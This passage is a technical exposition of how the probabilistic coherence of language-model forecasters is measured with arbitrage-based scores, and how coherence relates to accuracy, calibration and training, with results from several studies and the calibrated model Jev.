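| Conditional | A; B given A; A and B | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |
| Double conditional | A; B given A; C given A and B; all three | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) |
| Expected evidence | A; B; A given B; A given not B | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × (1 − P(B)) |

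A set of answers can meet one of these conditions and still be incoherent. For example, a forecaster who gives 0.5 to A, 0.5 to B, 0.6 to "A and B" and 0.4 to "A or B" satisfies the and-or equation but gives "A and B" a higher probability than either event alone.

### Putting a price on a violation

If a forecaster keeps trading at the same prices, a bettor can repeat the Dutch book described earlier any number of times and make an unlimited profit from even the smallest discrepancy. The profit alone is therefore not a usable score. Paleka and colleagues instead treat the stated probabilities as opening prices in a market where prices move as people trade.

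In a logarithmic market, a trader who moves the price of a statement from p₀ to p₁ earns ln p₁ − ln p₀ dollars if the statement is true and ln(1 − p₁) − ln(1 − p₀) if it is false. One of these amounts is always negative, so a trader who moves only one price risks losing money. The arbitrage profit is the largest amount the trader can guarantee by moving the prices of all the related questions.

Suppose the forecaster states a for A and b for not-A. The trader moves the prices to p and 1 − p, which sum to one because any remaining discrepancy would leave more guaranteed profit to collect. Over the two markets together, the trader earns

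$$2\ln p - \ln\big(a(1-b)\big) \quad \text{if A is true,}$$

$$2\ln(1-p) - \ln\big((1-a)\,b\big) \quad \text{if A is false.}$$

The amount earned if A is true rises with p, and the amount earned if A is false falls. The guaranteed profit is therefore largest where the two are equal, which happens when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-b)}{(1-a)\,b}}.$$

Substituting this value of p into either line gives the arbitrage profit:

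$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)\,b}\right).$$

For stated probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the square roots are 0.4472 and 0.5477. They sum to 0.9949, and the profit is 0.0102, or about one cent. The trader earns it by moving the price of A from 0.50 to 0.45 and the price of not-A from 0.60 to 0.55. With one-dollar tickets at fixed prices, the same discrepancy would be worth ten cents. The profit is smaller here because the trader sells about a fifth of a ticket of each kind before the prices sum to one, at an average excess of five cents per pair.

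Paleka and colleagues count a set of answers as a failure if the profit is at least 0.01, so this pair only just fails. The profit grows roughly with the square of the discrepancy, so answers of 0.5 and 0.51 yield only 0.0001. For the same discrepancy, the profit is larger when the probabilities are extreme. The pair 0.89 and 0.01 is also off by 0.10, but its profit is 0.057. The first answer implies an 11% chance that A is false, which is eleven times the 1% chance given by the second.

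The paper also has a frequentist measure, which allows for sampling noise. Imagine a forecaster with a perfect simulator of the world, who runs it n times for each question and reports how often the event happens. The answers would vary around the true probability p with a variance of p(1 − p)/n, so even this forecaster would rarely be exactly coherent. For negation, the frequentist measure divides the discrepancy by a term proportional to its expected spread:

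$$v = \frac{\lvert a+b-1\rvert}{\sqrt{a(1-a) + b(1-b) + 0.001}}$$

The 0.001 prevents division by zero. Paleka and colleagues set n to 400 and allow 2.58 standard deviations, which a noisy but otherwise coherent forecaster would exceed about 1% of the time. This puts the threshold at 0.129. The pair 0.5 and 0.6 scores 0.143 and fails, while 0.5 and 0.59 scores 0.128 and passes.

The value 400 was chosen so that the two measures would agree on simple cases, not as an estimate of how much any model's answers vary. A model can therefore fail on either measure merely because its answers differ when the same question is repeated.

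### Failure rates

The table gives the share of sets that failed on the arbitrage measure. OpenAI's o1-mini was one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering. GPT-4o, prompted to reason first, answered a separate collection of questions about events up to 2028.

| Check | o1-mini, market questions | o1-mini, news questions | GPT-4o, questions to 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 49% |
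| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 37% |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% | 7% |
| And | 24% | 23% | 23% |
| Or | 48% | 48% | 36% |
| And-or | 65% | 57% | 46% |
| But | 60% | 63% | 58% |
| Conditional | 41% | 66% | 66% |
| Double conditional | 30% | 54% | 65% |
| Expected evidence | 47% | 45% | 35% |

On market questions, o1-mini failed 58% of the negation checks but only 24% of the "and" checks, even though a conjunction is more complicated than a negation. This is partly because the "and" check only sets bounds. If a model gives A 0.6 and B 0.5, any answer from 0.1 to 0.5 for "A and B" is coherent. If it gives A 0.5, the only coherent answer for not-A is 0.5, though the check's tolerance allows roughly 0.4 to 0.6. A number picked at random would pass the "and" check at least 40% of the time and the negation check about 20% of the time. The consequence check also sets only a bound, and models rarely failed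 it.

But leniency can't be the whole explanation. For the same A and B, the "or" check allows an interval (0.6 to 1 in this example) as wide as the "and" check does, yet o1-mini failed the "or" check twice as often. On news questions, GPT-4o-mini failed the "and" check more often, 20% of the time versus 13% for the "or" check.

### Newer models, and how much of the incoherence is noise

These models date from 2024. Tests of newer models have used different questions or fewer checks, but they still find large violations. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, and gave it a news search tool. They used 1,587 questions published between May and July 2026 from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and public datasets. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the negation and a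 chain of events in which each event implies the next. For some questions, it also wrote a list of alternatives, exactly one of which must happen.

For negation pairs, the mean squared discrepancy was 0.047, the same as if the two probabilities had missed a sum of one by about 22 percentage points every time. For the lists of alternatives, it was 0.224, equivalent to missing by about 47 points every time.

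Yuan and colleagues also ran GPT-5.1 ten times on every question and averaged the answers. This cut the squared discrepancy by 76% for negation but by only 21% for lists of alternatives. Averaging ten independent runs should remove nine-tenths of the squared discrepancy caused by random variation, which implies that such variation caused about 85% of the total for negation and about a quarter for the lists. The discrepancy for the lists was therefore mostly systematic. The answers on negation may have varied from run to run because the searches turned up different articles.

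Fluri and colleagues had found less noise in the older models. Asking the identical question four times produced fewer than a fifth as many strong violations as rewording it. They had set the models to vary as little as possible and used the median of several runs, which would have removed much of the noise.

Training a model to forecast can improve calibration and coherence together. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 50,000 questions made from news articles. The training rewarded correct and well-calibrated answers but did not reward coherence. The paper reports better calibration on forecasting questions and on three general knowledge and reasoning tests. On Paleka and colleagues' questions about events up to 2028, the frequentist measure of coherence improved by 19%.

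### Do more coherent models forecast better?

If more coherent forecasters are also more accurate, a coherence test could stand in for an accuracy test on questions that will not resolve for years. Paleka and colleagues compared each forecaster's average violation with its Brier score. Lower is better for both, so a positive correlation means that more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

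| Check (arbitrage measure) | Correlation, market questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| And-or | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The consequence check, not shown, had correlations of 0.51 and 0.21.

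These correlations come from at most fourteen forecasters, several of which are the same model with a different prompt. With fourteen independent points, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.76 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.92, and about −0.75 to 0.21 for the correlation of −0.36. The link with the conditional check is therefore fairly secure, but the negative correlation for negation could easily be chance. The correlations may also partly reflect general ability, since better models tend to be better at most things. Error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test unrelated to forecasting, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier scores, not far below those of the ten checks combined.

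The results may differ between checks partly because some checks reward hedging. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks. It passes seven of the ten in total, failing only "but", conditional and double conditional. It fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. On news questions, the three checks it fails have the highest correlations. A model that moves its answers towards 50% when unsure looks more coherent on the other seven without becoming more accurate.

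Even a strong correlation with the Brier score would not show that coherent models are better calibrated, because calibration is only one part of that score. Brier scores, unlike the coherence scores, are also computed from outcomes, so they are reliable only if the models don't already know those outcomes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* warns that information from after the forecast date can leak into such tests in many ways.

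### ArbitrageForecaster

If incoherent models tend to be inaccurate, making a model coherent might also make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tried this with a program called ArbitrageForecaster. In its negation version, the program answers a question as follows:

1. It generates the negation of the question.
2. It asks a base model, GPT-4o-mini, for the probability of each in separate queries.
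3. It computes the prices to which a trader would move the two answers.
4. It returns the new price for the original question and discards the other.

If the base model gives 0.5 to a question and 0.6 to its negation, the program returns 0.45.

This procedure does not guarantee coherent answers. When someone asks the program about not-A, it generates the negation of not-A, which is A in new words. The base model may give this rewording a different probability from the one it gave the original. The researchers therefore repeated the procedure, each time using the previous round's program as the base model.

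After four rounds, the forecast is a weighted average of the base model's answers to the question in its original wording and negated one, two, three and four times. The weights are 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16, so the answer to the original wording counts for only a sixteenth. The average uses log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), after each answer is converted into a probability p for the original question.

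The cost rises quickly with more checks. Paleka and colleagues estimated that four rounds with all ten checks would cost about $2,500 per question, even with a cheap model, so they tried only negation, paraphrase and expected evidence. The table shows the negation version's results on news questions.

| Check | Failures, GPT-4o-mini alone | Failures after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 43% | 9% |
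| Paraphrase | 27% | 17% |
| Expected evidence | 27% | 25% |
| Consequence | 10% | 3% |
| Or | 13% | 4% |
| And | 20% | 65% |
| And-or | 38% | 66% |
| But | 75% | 91% |
| Conditional | 88% | 96% |
| Double conditional | 85% | 93% |

Negation failures fell from 43% to 9%, but the average violation over all ten checks rose by half, and the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201. The five checks that got worse are exactly those with a conjunction, such as "A and B" or "B but not A". This would make sense if the model handles the negation of a conjunction badly. Suppose it gives "A and B" 0.2 but gives "not both A and B" only 0.5. One round then raises "A and B" to 0.33, which is incoherent if the model gives A 0.3.

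The other versions had mixed results. Four rounds with the paraphrase check improved the Brier score to 0.175, and four with the expected evidence check improved it to 0.173, but using the negation and paraphrase checks together worsened it to 0.202. Paleka and colleagues concluded that the method does not reliably improve accuracy or scores on checks it does not target.

Fluri and colleagues had seen something similar with a simpler method. They told GPT-4 to write the opposite question and answer both together. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, while strong paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

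### Why coherence did not bring accuracy

These results don't contradict the projection theorem, which guarantees only that the nearest coherent answers have a lower total squared error across all the related questions. ArbitrageForecaster returns the answer to just one of those questions, and its Brier score counts only the original questions.

Take the answers 0.5 for A and 0.6 for not-A again, and suppose A happens. Moving A from 0.50 to 0.45 raises its squared error from 0.25 to 0.30. Moving not-A from 0.60 to 0.55 lowers its squared error from 0.36 to 0.30. The total falls from 0.610 to 0.605, but the program keeps the answer to A, which got worse. If A does not happen, the answer to A improves and the answer to not-A gets worse. Over many questions, the adjustment makes the original answers more accurate only if the answers to the negations add useful information, and it makes them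 less accurate if the answers to the negations are much worse.

The GPT-5.1 results let us work out the size of this effect. The model's Brier score was 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their negations, although both concern the same events. If we split each discrepancy equally, the two forms get the same score, which is the average of the old scores minus a quarter of the mean squared discrepancy:

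$$\frac{0.1517 + 0.1765}{2} - \frac{0.0468}{4} \approx 0.152$$

The error on the negated questions falls from 0.176 to 0.152, and the error on the original questions does not change. The total error falls by about 7%, as the theorem requires.

Yuan and colleagues projected the answers to all the related questions at once, not just the negations, which improved the Brier score on the original questions by 2.8%. They also gave GPT-5.1 all the related questions, its earlier forecasts, and the rules the forecasts had to satisfy. Its revised forecasts were perfectly coherent, but the Brier score on the original questions was 4% worse. This is compatible with the theorem because the model did not have to choose the coherent answers nearest to its earlier forecasts.

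Their own method does much better. They trained a smaller model to revise the forecasts after reading the reasoning behind each one, which improved the Brier score by 9.3% and cut the violations by more than 80%. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. However, the gain in accuracy had little to do with coherence. When they dropped the penalty for incoherence from the training, the Brier score improved by 9.7%. When they gave the model ten runs of the same question instead of a set of related ones, it improved by 8.9%. Neither figure differs significantly from 9.3%, but both variants left the forecasts far more incoherent.

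## Overlapping bets on the next day's stock return

Each of the ten checks above tests only one rule on a few questions. Andrews and Sarkar asked models about many overlapping events and tested whether all the answers could come from a single probability distribution. They used stock returns because it is easy to define overlapping events with them and to know in advance how those events are related.

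### Fourteen events from four ranges

The sample has 100 stock-days, with two randomly chosen stocks on each of 50 trading dates between August 15 and December 23, 2025. For each stock-day, the model received the stock's previous 60 daily returns and their dates, but not the company's name. Andrews and Sarkar divided the returns by their standard deviation, so a value of 1 means a gain of one standard deviation.

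The next day's return, z, falls in one of four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, or 1 and above. Four events cover a single range, six cover two ranges and four cover three, which makes 14. The complement of each event is also among the 14.

Andrews and Sarkar asked each question in a separate session, as if different users had asked, and the model had to write a probability with four decimals. Most of the experiments used GPT-OSS-120B, a model with freely available weights. OpenAI released it ten days before the sample begins, so it could not have learned the returns in training. They usually asked this model each question five times, and they asked each of 14 other models the 14 basic questions once.

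### The largest guaranteed profit

Suppose a bettor can buy or sell tickets on any of the 14 events at the model's stated probabilities. Let p_i be the probability of event i and b_i the number of one-dollar tickets the bettor buys on it, with a negative number for tickets sold. Let M_ij be 1 if event i is true when the return falls in range j, and 0 if it is false. The arbitrage profit is the most the bettor can be sure of earning:

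$$\ell(p) = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\ \min_{j}\ \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

The sum on the right is what the bettor earns if the return falls in range j. The bettor chooses the stakes that maximize the lowest of the four possible earnings. Purchases and sales together are limited to one ticket, which keeps the profit finite.

This is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. We maximize a number t, subject to the bettor earning at least t in each of the four ranges and staying within the limit.

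Andrews and Sarkar give an example from an unusually incoherent set of answers:

| Event | Stated probability | Bettor's stake |
|---|---|---|
| z from −1 to 0 | 0.4000 | buys 1/3 ticket |
| z from 0 to 1 | 0.3833 | buys 1/3 ticket |
| z from −1 to 1 | 0.8167 | sells 1/3 ticket |

The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but they add up to only 0.7833. The bettor pays $0.2611 for the first two tickets and receives $0.2722 for the third. If z falls between −1 and 1, the bettor collects a third of a dollar on one ticket and pays out the same amount on another. Otherwise no ticket pays. In both cases, the bettor keeps the difference of about $0.011.

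The profit also measures how far the answers are from being coherent. Take any coherent forecast g, which comes from some set of weights on the four ranges. Under those weights, the bettor's average profit is the sum of b_i(g_i − p_i). Because the stakes total at most one, this average cannot exceed the largest gap between g_i and p_i. A guaranteed profit cannot exceed an average profit, so it cannot exceed this gap either. The minimax theorem, a standard result about such problems, shows that the best stakes reach the limit set by the closest coherent forecast:

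$$\ell(p) = \min_{g\ \text{coherent}}\ \max_i\ \lvert g_i - p_i \rvert$$

In the example, the closest coherent answers are 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056. Each differs from the original answer by 0.011, the same as the profit. "Closest" here means the largest single change is as small as possible, whereas the projection described earlier minimizes the sum of squared changes.

### Fifteen models compared

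The average profit for GPT-OSS-120B was 0.0021 per unit staked. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding to four decimals could produce a profit of at most 0.00005, so the incoherence is real but small. On average, the answers for a stock-day could be made coherent by moving each one by at most about 0.2 percentage points.

GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the fifteen models. The least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, had an average profit of 0.1994, nearly a hundred times that of GPT-OSS-120B. Making Mistral's answers coherent would require moving at least one answer per stock-day by about 20 percentage points on average. The other thirteen models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, fell in between, so several models from 2026 were less coherent than an open one from 2025. Andrews and Sarkar had chosen GPT-OSS-120B for close study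 because early tests on other data suggested it was unusually coherent. They used each provider's default reasoning setting, so some of the spread may come from differences in how long the models reasoned.

The Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. The next day's return is so hard to predict that a forecaster can gain little beyond knowing how returns are usually distributed. A forecaster who always gives each range 25%, and adds these up for the combined events, scores 0.214 whatever happens. If the four ranges occurred 13%, 37%, 37% and 13% of the time, a forecaster who always stated those frequencies would score 0.198 on average.

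Even so, the more coherent models were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Part of this link follows from the projection theorem, which shows that incoherent answers carry squared error that a coherent set would avoid. If the largest gap is 0.2, the avoidable error is at least 0.2² spread over 14 answers, or about 0.003 per answer, which is about 15% of the range between the best and worst Brier scores. Some models may also have seen the returns in training, which would affect their accuracy.

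These results show that coherence goes together with accuracy, but not whether it goes together with calibration. Calibration is only one part of the Brier score, and Andrews and Sarkar did not report it separately. We can't work out a calibration error from the profits either. Every violation adds to the average profit, but the minimum calibration error derived earlier depends on average sums, in which errors in opposite directions cancel.

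*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) found a similar link within individual models. In one type of problem, a model read reports about a claim and each news source's past record. It then gave four probabilities in separate sessions: that the claim was true, that a source was careful, that the claim was true if the source was careful, and that the claim was true if the source was careless. The first should equal the average of the last two, weighted by the probability of each kind of source. Every problem had an exact correct probability, so Potash could measure errors without waiting for outcomes.

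The two most coherent of the seven models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, missed this equality by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. In every model, larger violations tended to occur with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. This is also partly arithmetic, because if two ways of calculating the same probability disagree, at least one must be wrong.

### What changes one model's coherence

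Andrews and Sarkar then varied the questions they asked GPT-OSS-120B. In one experiment, they showed it the histories of two stocks and added 16 joint events, such as "stock A falls below −1 and stock B falls between 0 and 1". The joint events raised the profit by 0.0024, more than the model's whole profit in the basic test.

Adding events to a set can never lower the profit, because the bettor can ignore the new events. To separate the effect of the logical links from the effect of size, Andrews and Sarkar compared two kinds of eight-event sets, each containing the four ranges for stock A and four joint events. In the linked sets, the joint events divided up one of stock A's ranges, so their probabilities had to add up to that range's probability. In the other sets, each joint event belonged to a different range and only had to be no more likely than that range. The profit was 0.0010 higher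 for the linked sets. A similar experiment with two days instead of two stocks gave a difference of 0.0021. An exact sum is easier to miss than an upper limit, so the model doesn't necessarily reason worse about linked events.

Coherence also depended on what else was in the prompt, even when the 14 events stayed the same.

| Change to the basic test | Effect on the profit |
|---|---|
| Added how often past returns fell in each range | lower |
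| Told the model to count the returns in each range, then use judgment | much higher |
| Named the company | slightly higher |
| Named the company and added a news headline | much higher |
| Asked about an event and its complement together | lower |
| Asked about two loosely related events together | higher |
| Asked about all 14 events together | almost zero |

The worked example suggests a reason for the first two results. The model had seen 60 returns, and its three probabilities equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60. It probably counted the returns in each range and made a mistake, because 24 and 23 add up to 47, not 49. Supplying the frequencies makes counting unnecessary, while telling the model to count and then adjust the results creates more chances for answers to differ between sessions.

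The result about news headlines matters more in practice because people normally add relevant news to improve a forecast, and here adding it made the forecasts less consistent with one another.

Andrews and Sarkar also added short personal notes from the person asking for the forecast. Six of the seven notes significantly increased incoherence, including "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a remark that the person's phone battery was at 70%. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism and one in which the person admitted knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. Such details could increase the profit about tenfold.

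A very small pull towards the number would be enough to cause this. If a note moved every answer one-twentieth of the way towards 70%, the probabilities of the four ranges would add up to 1.09. A bettor who sold a quarter of a ticket on each would be certain to earn 0.0225. But the note about coffee contains no number, so a pull towards the number cannot be the whole explanation.

The gut feeling is less clearly irrelevant than the phone battery, because a model that gave some weight to the person's opinion might be responding sensibly within each session. Its answers would still conflict across sessions. The same note accompanied every question, so the person in effect gave 70% both to an event and, in another session, to its complement.

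Averaging repeated answers helped only a little, far less than it had for GPT-5.1's negation pairs, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs. How much averaging helps can also differ between models on the same test. Potash asked some questions in three wordings and found that GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average violation. GLM's violations mostly changed with the wording, so averaging would reduce them, but many of Gemini's persisted across all three.

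### Does the model have a consistent view?

When GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions in one session, the remaining incoherence was about what rounding would produce. The model can therefore follow the rules of probability when related events appear together. The rise in incoherence for loosely related pairs suggests that the benefit comes from seeing the logical relations between questions, not simply from answering several at once.

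The model may have a consistent set of probabilities for the stock's return but not use them properly when it is given only one question. Or it may have no settled probabilities and construct them during the joint session. This would be easy, because once it has chosen probabilities for three of the ranges, the other 11 answers follow by arithmetic.

We could tell whether a model has a settled view or constructs a new one in each session by asking all 14 questions several times, each time with a different irrelevant note. A model with a settled view should give roughly the same answers each time. If it constructs a new view, its answers could be coherent within each session but differ between sessions. Andrews and Sarkar did not report such a comparison.

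For GPT-OSS-120B, the first interpretation is plausible in the basic test. Its separate answers were already very close to a coherent set and rarely changed when the questions were repeated, as we would expect if it worked from the same 60 returns each time and made occasional mistakes. We have much less reason to think this of Mistral Small 3.2. Andrews and Sarkar tried the joint question only on GPT-OSS-120B, which was already the most coherent model.

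*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) also gives a theoretical reason to doubt that a language model must have a single view. Suppose a model is trained to predict the writing of two people who disagree about a claim. The one who believes it writes 80% of the formal texts, and the one who denies it writes 80% of the casual ones. A perfect predictor will give the claim a probability of 0.8 in a formal context and 0.2 in a casual one. A bettor can buy a $1 ticket on the claim for 20 cents in the casual context, sell one for 80 cents in the formal context, and keep 60 cents whether or not the claim is true.

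Each of the two probabilities is correct as a prediction of what the author will write, so more data will not make them agree. But a casual question to a chatbot is not evidence against the claim. The theorem applies to a model trained only to predict text, and the further training that makes it an assistant may reduce the effect.

Asking related questions together is not a general solution either. Li and colleagues sent ten related questions in one request to Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and its answers were no more coherent than when they sent the questions separately. As described earlier, GPT-5.1's related forecasts became perfectly coherent but less accurate when it revised them together. Someone who needs only one probability also usually won't think to ask for the other 13.

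### Training on the guaranteed profit

Since the profit can be computed without knowing the outcome, it could also be used to train models. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes generating sets of events with known logical relations, asking a model about each event, and penalizing it in proportion to the profit. There are almost unlimited questions to ask, including ones about the distant future. For example, Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about one-day returns two, five and ten years ahead, and found profits of 0.007 to 0.008, more than three times the profit for the next day.

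The linear program also shows how to correct the answers. If the bettor's best stake on an event is b_i, a small increase in the event's probability changes the profit by −b_i times the increase. In the worked example, training to reduce the profit would therefore raise the two probabilities on which the bettor bought tickets and lower the one on which the bettor sold. If a model writes its probabilities as text, a developer can use reinforcement learning, which makes higher-reward answers more likely, and set a higher reward for a lower profit.

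Andrews ran no training experiments and warns that coherence is not enough, because a model trained only to reduce the bettor's profit might stop using evidence. In the stock test, always giving each range 25% would bring that profit to zero, even if the model ignored the 60 returns. Answering 50% to everything would not, since a bettor could sell a quarter of a ticket on each range and earn 0.25.

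Dragonevskiy's experiments show that this kind of failure can happen. Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on simple factual claims, using first-token probabilities. One version learned only from the correct answers. A second also received a penalty for the profit someone could make by betting on a claim and its negation, or on the same claim in two question formats, one Russian and one English. A third had a further penalty based on the Brier score for claims whose truth was known.

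| Training | Profit from negation (median) | Profit from two formats (mean) | Accuracy on new facts | Accuracy on chains of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 | 55% | 73% |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83% | 94% |
| Facts and profit penalty | 0.003 | 0.043 | 79% | 70% |
| Facts, profit penalty and Brier penalty | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 85% | 91% |

Training on facts alone made the model much more accurate but no more coherent. Adding the profit penalty nearly eliminated the incoherence between claims and their negations, but two of the four runs fell to chance on the chains of comparisons. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse. In one, the model gave every claim a probability of about 0.5. In the other, it gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with one another but mostly unrelated to the truth.

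The Brier penalty mostly prevented this, and eight of ten runs met the experiment's standard for stability. These runs also used a smaller profit penalty and kept the best version of the model from each run, but four runs with the original profit penalty did well too. When Dragonevskiy removed the profit penalty and kept the Brier penalty, the negation profit was 0.118 and the profit from two formats was 0.137. The profit penalty therefore produced most of the gain in coherence, while the Brier penalty kept the answers tied to actual outcomes. But the Brier penalty requires known answers, so the version that worked still needed outcome labels.

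With a 7-billion-parameter model, one of four runs still collapsed. Four later runs with adjusted penalties did not, which is encouraging, but four runs are too few to establish that the problem is solved. A low profit can also mislead, because a model can be coherent but wrong, like the dogmatist described earlier. Before any training, the larger model's median profit was only 0.0001 on a mix of checks within a single question format, but nearly all its probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

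Training for agreement can improve accuracy if one of the conflicting answers is already good. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a model to imitate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own chance of heads. For half the coins, the model also learned to state that chance as a number. For the other half, it was trained only on flips. It could imitate these coins well but was bad at stating their chances of heads, so its sampled frequencies were better than its verbalized probabilities.

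Pres and colleagues then rewarded the model for stating chances that predicted its own flips, without revealing the true chances. For the 40 coins used in training, the R² between stated and true chances rose from −0.40 to 0.60. An R² of 1 is perfect, and a negative value is worse than giving every coin the average chance. On ten coins left out of training, it reached 0.63. The method worked because the model's flips already reflected the true chances, and the training changed only the stated numbers. If the flips had been wrong, the same reward would have taught the model to state the wrong chances.

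For real forecasts, Yuan and colleagues trained with both the Brier score, calculated only on the original questions, whose outcomes they knew, and the coherence penalty, applied to the original and generated questions. The penalty made the forecasts much more coherent but did not account for their improved accuracy.

They also tried Platt scaling, a standard way to improve calibration, which fits one curve to past forecasts and outcomes and uses it to adjust every new forecast. This increased the violations for negations and lists of alternatives by 28% and made the Brier score 1.7% worse. The curve adjusts each forecast separately from related ones. For example, if it lowers every 25% forecast to 20%, four alternatives that added up to 100% will add up to only 80%.

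## A model trained for calibrated decisions, tested on statements and their negations

TypeSafe AI trained its model Jev to produce calibrated probabilities directly, whereas Platt scaling corrects a model's probabilities after training. The user sends Jev a document and some questions, and it returns the probability of "yes" for a yes-or-no question, or a probability for each option on a list. TypeSafe released Jev on September 15, 2026, for small decisions inside software, such as whether to flag a message. It calls the training method "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions", but Tang and Zheng note in *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of 28 early papers on Jev and similar models, that the architecture, training data and reward are not public.

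### How well calibrated Jev is

In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) sent identical requests from 37 public datasets to Jev and Qwen3.8-27B. They switched off Qwen's reasoning and used its first-token probabilities.

| Type of question | ECE, Jev | ECE, Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one option from a list | 0.028 | 0.063 |
| A single yes-or-no question | 0.052 | 0.113 |
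| A yes-or-no question about each of several labels | 0.168 | 0.119 |

On single yes-or-no questions, Jev slightly underestimated the probability of "yes". Its average was 0.465, while "yes" was correct 51.8% of the time. On datasets with several possible labels per text, its probabilities were much too high, averaging 0.209 for labels that applied only 4.1% of the time. In one of these datasets, Jev has to judge whether a comment expresses each of 28 emotions. Because it answers each question in isolation, it cannot take into account that usually only one or two emotions apply.

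Jev's calibration also varied by task in other tests. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), its ECE ranged from 0.009 for sorting customer requests to 0.271 for classifying hate speech. *TypedBench* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.123 for a question about whether an email is phishing, although Jev answered it correctly 98.4% of the time. With so few wrong answers, most of that error must come from underconfidence. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (2026) tested Jev on questions with known true probabilities, and the probabilities it gave for yes-or-no answers were off by about 8 percentage points on average.

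Pooling results can hide these differences. Tang and Zheng describe a study of failure detection in AI systems in which Jev's ECE was 0.047 on the pooled benchmarks but 0.168 on the median benchmark. Jev's probabilities were too high on some benchmarks and too low on others, so the errors partly cancelled when pooled.

So Jev is well calibrated on many tasks, and on single yes-or-no questions it does about as well as the best models described earlier. None of these tests compared its answer to a statement with its answer to that statement's negation.

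### Ten questions about one label

Li and colleagues made that comparison with 160 items, each with exactly one correct label out of three. In 100 of them, the task is to say whether a premise makes a hypothesis definitely true (entailment), makes it definitely false (contradiction), or leaves it open (neutral). The other 60 come from PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with passages from the corresponding papers. For these, the task is to say whether the evidence supports the answer "yes" (affirmative), supports "no" (negative), or is inconclusive.

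In one item, the premise is that routine screening for substance abuse will require emergency doctors to feel responsible for the problem. The hypothesis is that routine screening does nothing to prevent substance abuse. Of 100 people who labelled this item, 3 chose entailment, 37 neutral and 60 contradiction. A model that assigned exactly those probabilities would answer the ten questions as follows.

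| Question | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true that the label is X? | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Is it true that the label is not X? | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Is it true that the label is either Y or Z (the other two)? | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Which label applies? (one question) | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.60 |

For the model's probabilities to be coherent, the first row must sum to one, the second and third rows must each equal one minus the first, and the last row must equal the first.

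TypeSafe warns users that separate answers may not fit together in this way. It says a choice from a list is relative to the options, while a yes-or-no question is absolute. That would be a fair defence if the yes-or-no questions didn't specify the alternatives, but Li and colleagues defined all three labels in every question and said that exactly one applied.

They sent Jev each question in a separate request. They gave Qwen3.8-27B the same questions, also with reasoning switched off, and used two readouts. The table shows the results for the 480 pairs of a statement and its negation.

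| | Jev | Qwen, verbalized | Qwen, first-token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the sum from one | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.293 |
| Average sum | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| Pairs off by more than 0.1 | 19.0% | 11.9% | 66.5% |
| Pairs with both answers above 0.5 | 31 | 47 | 4 |
| Pairs with both answers below 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 196 |

Jev was the most coherent on average, though its probabilities for a statement and its negation still missed summing to 1 by about 0.06. Qwen's written probabilities missed by more than 0.1 less often than Jev's, but those misses were large. Most of Qwen's written probabilities were 0.95 or 0.05, so a mistake on one answer can easily result in 0.95 for both a statement and its negation.

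Based on its first-token probabilities, Qwen rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 pairs (41%). The label "entailment" was the worst case, with an average probability of 0.11 for the label and 0.42 for its negation. These add up to 0.53, but they should add up to 1.

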